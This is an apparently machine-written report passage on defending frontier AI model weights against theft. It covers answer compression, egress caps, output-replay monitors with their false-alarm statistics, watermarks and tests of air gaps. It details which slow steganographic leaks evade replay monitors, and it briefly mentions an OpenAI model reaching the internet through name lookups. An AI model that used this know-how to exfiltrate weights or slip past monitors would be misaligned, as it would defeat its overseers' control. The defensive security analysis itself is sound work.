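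3. The coder starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1. Each token in the answer narrows the range to a slice, whose width is proportional to the token's probability.
4. The inner centre sends a number from the final slice, with just enough digits to identify it.
5. The outer centre runs its own copy of the weak model, checks which slice the number falls in at each step, and recovers the tokens one by one.

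A token to which the weak model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. That is 1 bit at 50 percent and 0.15 bits at 90 percent. Without any prediction, identifying a token takes about 15 bits.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured the savings on real chatbot conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. With the open-weight Mistral-7B as the weak model, text shrank to 0.18 of its original size. With fine-tuning add-ons for ten topics, it shrank to 0.09. When software chose the add-on from the customer's question alone, the text still shrank to 0.10, even though the software picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time.

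The starting size is 15 bits per token, so a ratio of 0.09 means about 1.4 bits per token. Compared with plain text, the reduction is about 25-fold, but the traffic estimates in the previous section already assumed a compact format, so the 0.09 ratio applies to them almost directly. The result is still well above Redwood Research's optimistic figure of 0.1 bits per token.

The two copies of the weak model have to calculate exactly the same probabilities. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, and one mismatch can garble the rest of the answer. A company can use matching hardware and software at both ends and restart the coder at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues still consider this an open problem.

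In tests on competition mathematics, asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression lowered the ratio to between 0.03 and 0.04. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals. This method suits customers who want the solution to an equation better than those who want a full explanation, although a weak model outside the network could expand the text again.

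### Ten yes/no questions

The most extreme method sends only ten bits. A weak model outside drafts an answer and writes ten yes/no questions about it. The strong model answers them, and the weak model revises the draft. The questions don't have to cross the link, because the inner centre can reproduce them by running its own copy of the weak model.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's Haiku as the weak model and Opus as the strong one. Of the problems that Haiku initially got wrong but a stronger model could solve, the method let Haiku solve 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. As a control, they had Haiku answer its own questions, which transfers nothing from Opus.

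| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers | Opus writes and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% | 64% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% | 52% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7% | 8% | 13% |

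Most of the improvement also appeared in the control. Answers from Opus added at most nine percentage points, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better without them. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct solution while answering, which it would not have when serving a customer.

The larger gains in programming and expert questions came when Opus wrote the questions too. Those questions would have to cross the link, so the ten-bit figure no longer applies. Rinberg says in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that the method is not ready for production. It might still work as a first attempt, with ordinary compression as the fallback when the inner centre can tell that the weak model has failed.

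### The two effects together

Compressing the answers lengthens the delay by the factor they shrink, which is about 11 for text compressed to 0.09 of its size. Compressing the weights shortens the delay by a factor of 14. With both compressed, the delay is 11 ÷ 14, or about 0.8, times what it would be if neither side compressed anything.

The table applies this to a model whose weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits and a service that sends 1 TB of text a day. It assumes that the company lowers its cap to match the size of the compressed answers and that the thief can use the link's full capacity.

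| Compression of weights | Answers uncompressed (1 TB a day) | Arithmetic coding with add-ons (90 GB a day) | Short rewrites, compressed (30 GB a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 days | 22 days | 67 days |
| 6.4-fold (2.5 bits) | 7.5 hours | 3.5 days | 10 days |
| 14-fold | 3.4 hours | 1.6 days | 4.8 days |
| 32-fold | 1.5 hours | 17 hours | 2.1 days |

Rinberg estimated delays of 10 days with add-ons and 20 days with rewriting for a 1 TB model, assuming the thief did not compress the weights. If the thief compresses the weights and the company compresses its answers, a busy public service gets a delay of a few days. That is still worth having, because a company that left its answers uncompressed would have only 3.4 hours to catch a thief who compressed the weights 14-fold.

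Compression can't provide the two-year delay at this volume of traffic, because the text would have to shrink about 5,000-fold and even the question method, at its best, shrinks an answer only about 1,700-fold.

Compressing the answers may also make stolen data harder to hide in them. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief can hide nearly 5 bits in each word. Ordinary chatbot text contains about 1.9 bits of information per word, based on the 1.4 bits per token that Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured. Answers with 5 hidden bits per word would be less predictable than ordinary text and compress noticeably worse. A thief who stayed within 1.9 bits per word would need about 480 days, instead of 188, to steal the weights compressed 32-fold. This is an inference from two separate experiments, and it would not hold for pictures or sound.

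### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried to make a model harder to compress. Compression exploits similarities between weights, so they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix. This made the model 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would add only 6 to 19 days to a 188-day theft. For a frontier developer, that is a small benefit for the extra training and the risk to the model's quality.

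Brown and colleagues also found a weakness in regularly rearranging the weights, the idea behind Redwood Research's proposal to shuffle neurons. They tested a version that rotates the weights in the model's attention layers. Two of the weight matrices in such a layer change with every rotation, but their product has to stay the same or the model would behave differently. A thief can use the product to convert pieces stolen at different times to a common form. They recovered one layer easily, but recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so defeating the defence may still take a thief time and computing power.

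A forensic watermark can help a company trace a stolen copy, though it doesn't slow the theft. Brown and colleagues encoded 128 bits, enough to record when and where a server received its copy, and spread them as tiny changes across randomly chosen weights in one layer. This took a tenth of a second on one chip. They could still read the full mark after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

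That test was mild, because repairing a compressed copy of Qwen2-1.5B took 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the test used. The test also did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The company needs the stolen weights themselves to read the mark, so a watermark is most useful if a thief publishes or sells the model, and of little use if a foreign state keeps it on a closed network. Still, marking a copy takes only a tenth of a second, so the company could put a different mark on every server.

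## Watching the link and testing the isolation

An egress cap limits how much data leaves, whatever the data is. If an intruder hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers, the byte count looks normal and the text may too. To catch this theft, a company has to check whether its model would have written each answer.

### How output replay works

Language models pick their words partly at random, but the randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that determines every random choice that follows. A company that fixes the seed in advance can therefore repeat the choices on another machine. This is output replay:

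1. A trusted device generates a seed for each question and records both.
2. The model gives every possible next token a score. The server uses the seed to produce a random number for each token, adds it to the score, and outputs the token with the highest total.
3. A tamper-evident log stores the answer as it leaves.
4. A trusted machine with its own copy of the weights goes through the answer and recomputes the totals at each position. Each token should be the one with the highest total.

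Perfect agreement is rare because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on details such as how many other questions the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose its top-scoring token. In the paper's own experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched when the seed was fixed, and those that differed usually had only two or three possible values.

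That leaves little room for hidden data. If 2 percent of tokens can take two or three values, each of those tokens can carry at most 1 to 1.6 bits, which averages 0.02 to 0.03 bits per token over the whole answer.

The trusted machine reads an answer all at once instead of writing it token by token, which is often three to five times as efficient. Checking every answer would therefore take 20 to 33 percent as much computing power as producing them. Checking a random sample would take far less. If 1 percent of answers carried stolen data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, although confirming a leak might require many more. Sampling also detects a theft only after some of the data has left.

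Replay works only if the intruder can't reach the seed generator, the log or the trusted machine, and can't predict which answers the company will check. The trusted machine holds another copy of the weights that the company must guard, but it needs to send very little data. One pass-or-fail bit per answer comes to about 47 MB a day for a service that generates 500 billion tokens daily.

Replay also finds ordinary faults. Karvonen and colleagues could detect within 300 tokens that a server was running a 4-bit copy of a model instead of the full version. They mention a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went unnoticed for weeks. A company could justify the system just for finding faults like these.

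Removing the rounding noise would leave a thief even less room. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that calculates in whole numbers, so a full replay can be compared exactly with the original. The experiments tested only honest machines, which agreed with each other, and a protocol for catching dishonest ones still has to be worked out. *LLM-42* (2026) replays recent tokens in a fixed order and releases them to the user only after this check. It is meant to make answers repeatable, and an intruder who controlled the server could presumably switch the check off, so a security version would need to run the check on a separate machine.

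A server could instead attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the right calculation, but generating the proof is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so proving a 1,000-word answer would take about 41 days.

### A 200-fold slowdown

Rinberg led a team that tested replay against weight theft in November 2025. They ran 500 real chatbot prompts through four open-weight models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and calculated the most data that any method of hiding it could get past the check. On the largest model, this was less than 0.5 percent of the 16 bits a token could carry in theory, or about 0.08 bits. The check would slow a theft by more than 200 times, so one that would otherwise take two days would take more than a year.

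That comparison favors replay because its baseline is a thief who fills every token with stolen data, which would produce gibberish. Ordinary chatbot text has room for about 1.4 bits of stolen data per token, so against a thief who already has to write normally, the slowdown is closer to 17 times. The 0.5 percent is also an upper limit. It assumes that the thief has an exact copy of the model's probabilities outside the building, so a real thief would probably get less out.

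The team reported false alarms on less than 0.01 percent of honest tokens. An appendix mentions a rate of 1 percent, but only as an example of setting the threshold, and later results fit the lower figure. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr applied the same rule to a 3-billion-parameter model in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Their results imply that the rule flagged about four of 250 honest answers. The 250 answers contained about 52,000 tokens, so a 1 percent rate would have meant about 500 flagged tokens.

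Even 0.01 percent is a lot for a busy service. At 500 billion tokens a day, it comes to 50 million false flags.

### Pooling the evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the alarm on single tokens with a running score. It starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by a factor after each answer:

factor = 1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a certain size and 0 if it doesn't. q is the highest plausible rate of such answers in honest traffic, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. If q is 5 percent and λ is 4, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 4.8 and one without multiplies it by 0.8. When 5 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to rise.

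The monitor keeps seven of these scores, for mismatches of different sizes, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. With honest traffic, the chance that the average ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for a bad estimate of q brings the total false-alarm risk to at most 1 percent.

The simpler of the two attacks tested set off the new monitor's alarm in all 1,000 simulated runs on each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Honest traffic never set it off. The earlier rule, which raises an alarm at the first flagged token, gave false alarms in 98 to 100 percent of honest runs of 250 answers. This comparison is slightly unfair to Rinberg's team, who had left each company to decide how to combine the flags. The new monitor missed some slower leaks, of a few hundredths of a bit per token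 or less, throughout the 250 answers.

More calibration data would probably help with those. The experiment estimated q from only 125 answers per model. If six of them contain a mismatch, the highest plausible rate is about 14 percent, nearly three times the observed rate. If 6,000 out of 125,000 answers did, the highest plausible rate would be about 5 percent, and a much smaller excess would be detectable.

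The company has to recalibrate whenever it changes the hardware or software, or when customers start asking different kinds of questions. It needs clean machines for this, because if an intruder is already present, the leak becomes part of the baseline. Intrusions have gone unnoticed for years.

### What can still leak

The table assumes that a service generates 500 billion tokens a day, or 1 TB at 2 bytes per token, and that a thief can read all of them.

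| Hidden data per token | Leak per day | Time for 1 TB | Time if compressed 14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (no check at all) | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.7 hours |
| 1.4 bits (text must look normal) | 88 GB | 11 days | 20 hours |
| 0.08 bits (limit from Rinberg's team) | 5 GB | 200 days | 14 days |
| 0.03 bits (a slow leak that went unseen) | 1.9 GB | 533 days | 38 days |

The last row works out as follows:

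8 trillion bits ÷ (0.03 × 500 billion tokens a day) = 533 days

The 2 TB model from the earlier examples would take twice as long, or about 76 days if compressed. This is much better than the few days that a cap and compressed answers provide, but still well short of two years.

A thief who has to collect the answers through fake accounts, and gets 0.2 percent of the traffic that way, would need 52 years instead of 38 days. The short times in the table assume the thief has also broken into the outer data centre, where all the answers pass.

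Compressing the answers further doesn't improve these figures, because replay limits what each token can hide, however few bits it takes up on the link. The cap is still necessary because replay doesn't check data that leaves outside the answers. The experiments covered only text, so they provide no evidence about services that send pictures or video.

Small secrets leak quickly even at 0.03 bits per token. An encryption key takes about 8,500 tokens to leak, or six or seven 1,000-word answers. A 100 MB fine-tuning add-on would take about 77 minutes of the whole service's traffic.

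### Testing the boundary

One control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue for US government systems, calls for regular "exfiltration tests" at a frequency each organisation chooses. It also suggests penetration testing and watching for unusual traffic volumes, but doesn't set out a test procedure. A sensible programme for an AI company would have five parts, run by people who don't report to the team that operates the network.

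The first test is an independent byte count. The assessor attaches a separate meter to the outgoing fibre for a week, sends a known amount of test data, and compares the result with the company's own meters. Even small differences need an explanation, because on a link that carries 1 TB a day, 0.2 percent is 2 GB a day, enough to remove a compressed 2 TB model in about ten weeks. The assessor should also try to exceed the cap, and then cut the power to the device that enforces it. NIST wants such devices to fail securely, so the link should stop carrying data.

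Planted files test whether staff and software notice a theft. The assessor fills a file with random numbers in the same format as the weights, so that nothing valuable is at risk, and asks a trusted employee with ordinary access to get it out of the network. The employee should try the main link as well as logs, crash reports, backups and files for suppliers. Repeating the test with files of different sizes shows how much data can leave before anyone reacts. The assessor can test replay in the same way, by slipping altered answers into the log without telling the monitoring team.

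A search for forgotten connections should start with the cables. NIST warns that separate networks may share equipment rooms, wiring closets and cable routes, and recommends clearly marked, physically separate trays and patch panels. One cable in the wrong socket can join two networks. The assessor can also put a test machine inside the isolated network and have it try to contact an outside server by every common method, including the name lookups OpenAI's model used to get online in September. The machine should keep trying for weeks, because a supplier's connection may be live only during maintenance.

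Guards and searches need testing too. Volunteers can carry blank memory cards through the exits, in their clothes and inside broken equipment. Ten catches in ten attempts are consistent with guards who miss one card in four. The assessor needs 59 attempts without a miss to be 95 percent confident that guards catch at least 95 percent of cards.

Finally, drills measure how long staff take to cut the link after an alarm. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, the compressed 2 TB model can leave in 1.4 days, so responding on Monday to an alarm from Friday evening would be too late. Whoever is on duty must be allowed to disconnect paying customers without an executive's approval. A drill won't show whether they are willing to do this unless it includes actually cutting the link.

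### What auditors found at Los Alamos

The public record on Los Alamos suggests what such tests might find. The usable ports found after the 2006 theft violated a seven-year-old order. Friedman (2007), the Department of Energy's inspector general, testified that after a security incident in 1999 the energy secretary had told the weapons laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data to unclassified devices. In an earlier memo, which Fox News (2015) describes, Friedman reported that some security policies didn't exist and that staff ignored others or applied them inconsistently. By then, the laboratory had spent tens of millions of dollars on better security.

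Official approval did not guarantee security either. Government Executive's *Energy told to tighten cybersecurity policies* (2008) reports on an audit of how the Department of Energy certified its national security systems. The auditors found problems similar to those that led to the 2006 theft from Los Alamos and warned that a similar theft could happen again.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Los Alamos's classified network in *Information Security* (2009). The auditors found failures to verify users' identities, restrict their access, encrypt classified information and monitor compliance, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009). They largely blamed a decentralised security programme that enforced its rules unevenly, according to Route Fifty's *Security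 lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* (2009).

These audits are old, and the weaknesses they found don't prove that anything was stolen. But the audited organisation has decades of experience with isolation and a legal duty to maintain it. A company that is new to air gaps should expect its first audit to go worse. It should also test the controls inside the network as if the gap had already failed, because staff can easily come to rely on the gap and neglect those controls.

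### Signs that a gap exists only on paper

An assessor can spot some problems in a day, before any formal test.

| Sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Nobody can produce a full list of machines and cables | Nobody knows whether the network is isolated |
| New public software runs inside within hours of its release | Someone has a live link or skips the inbound checks |
| Machines inside can look up new website names | A server is passing queries to the internet |
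| A supplier diagnoses faults from its own office | The supplier has a remote connection |
| Ports are disabled only in software | An administrator or malware can turn them back on |
| Exceptions have no owner or end date | Temporary openings have become permanent |
| The drive register doesn't match the racks | A missing drive could go unnoticed |
| Staff know the date of every test | The results reflect preparation, not normal practice |

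For exceptions, NIST also requires a documented reason and a regular review of the whole list.

The assessor should also ask a few engineers, in private, how they would get a 10 GB file out of the building by that evening. If any of them knows a way, the assessor should test it first.
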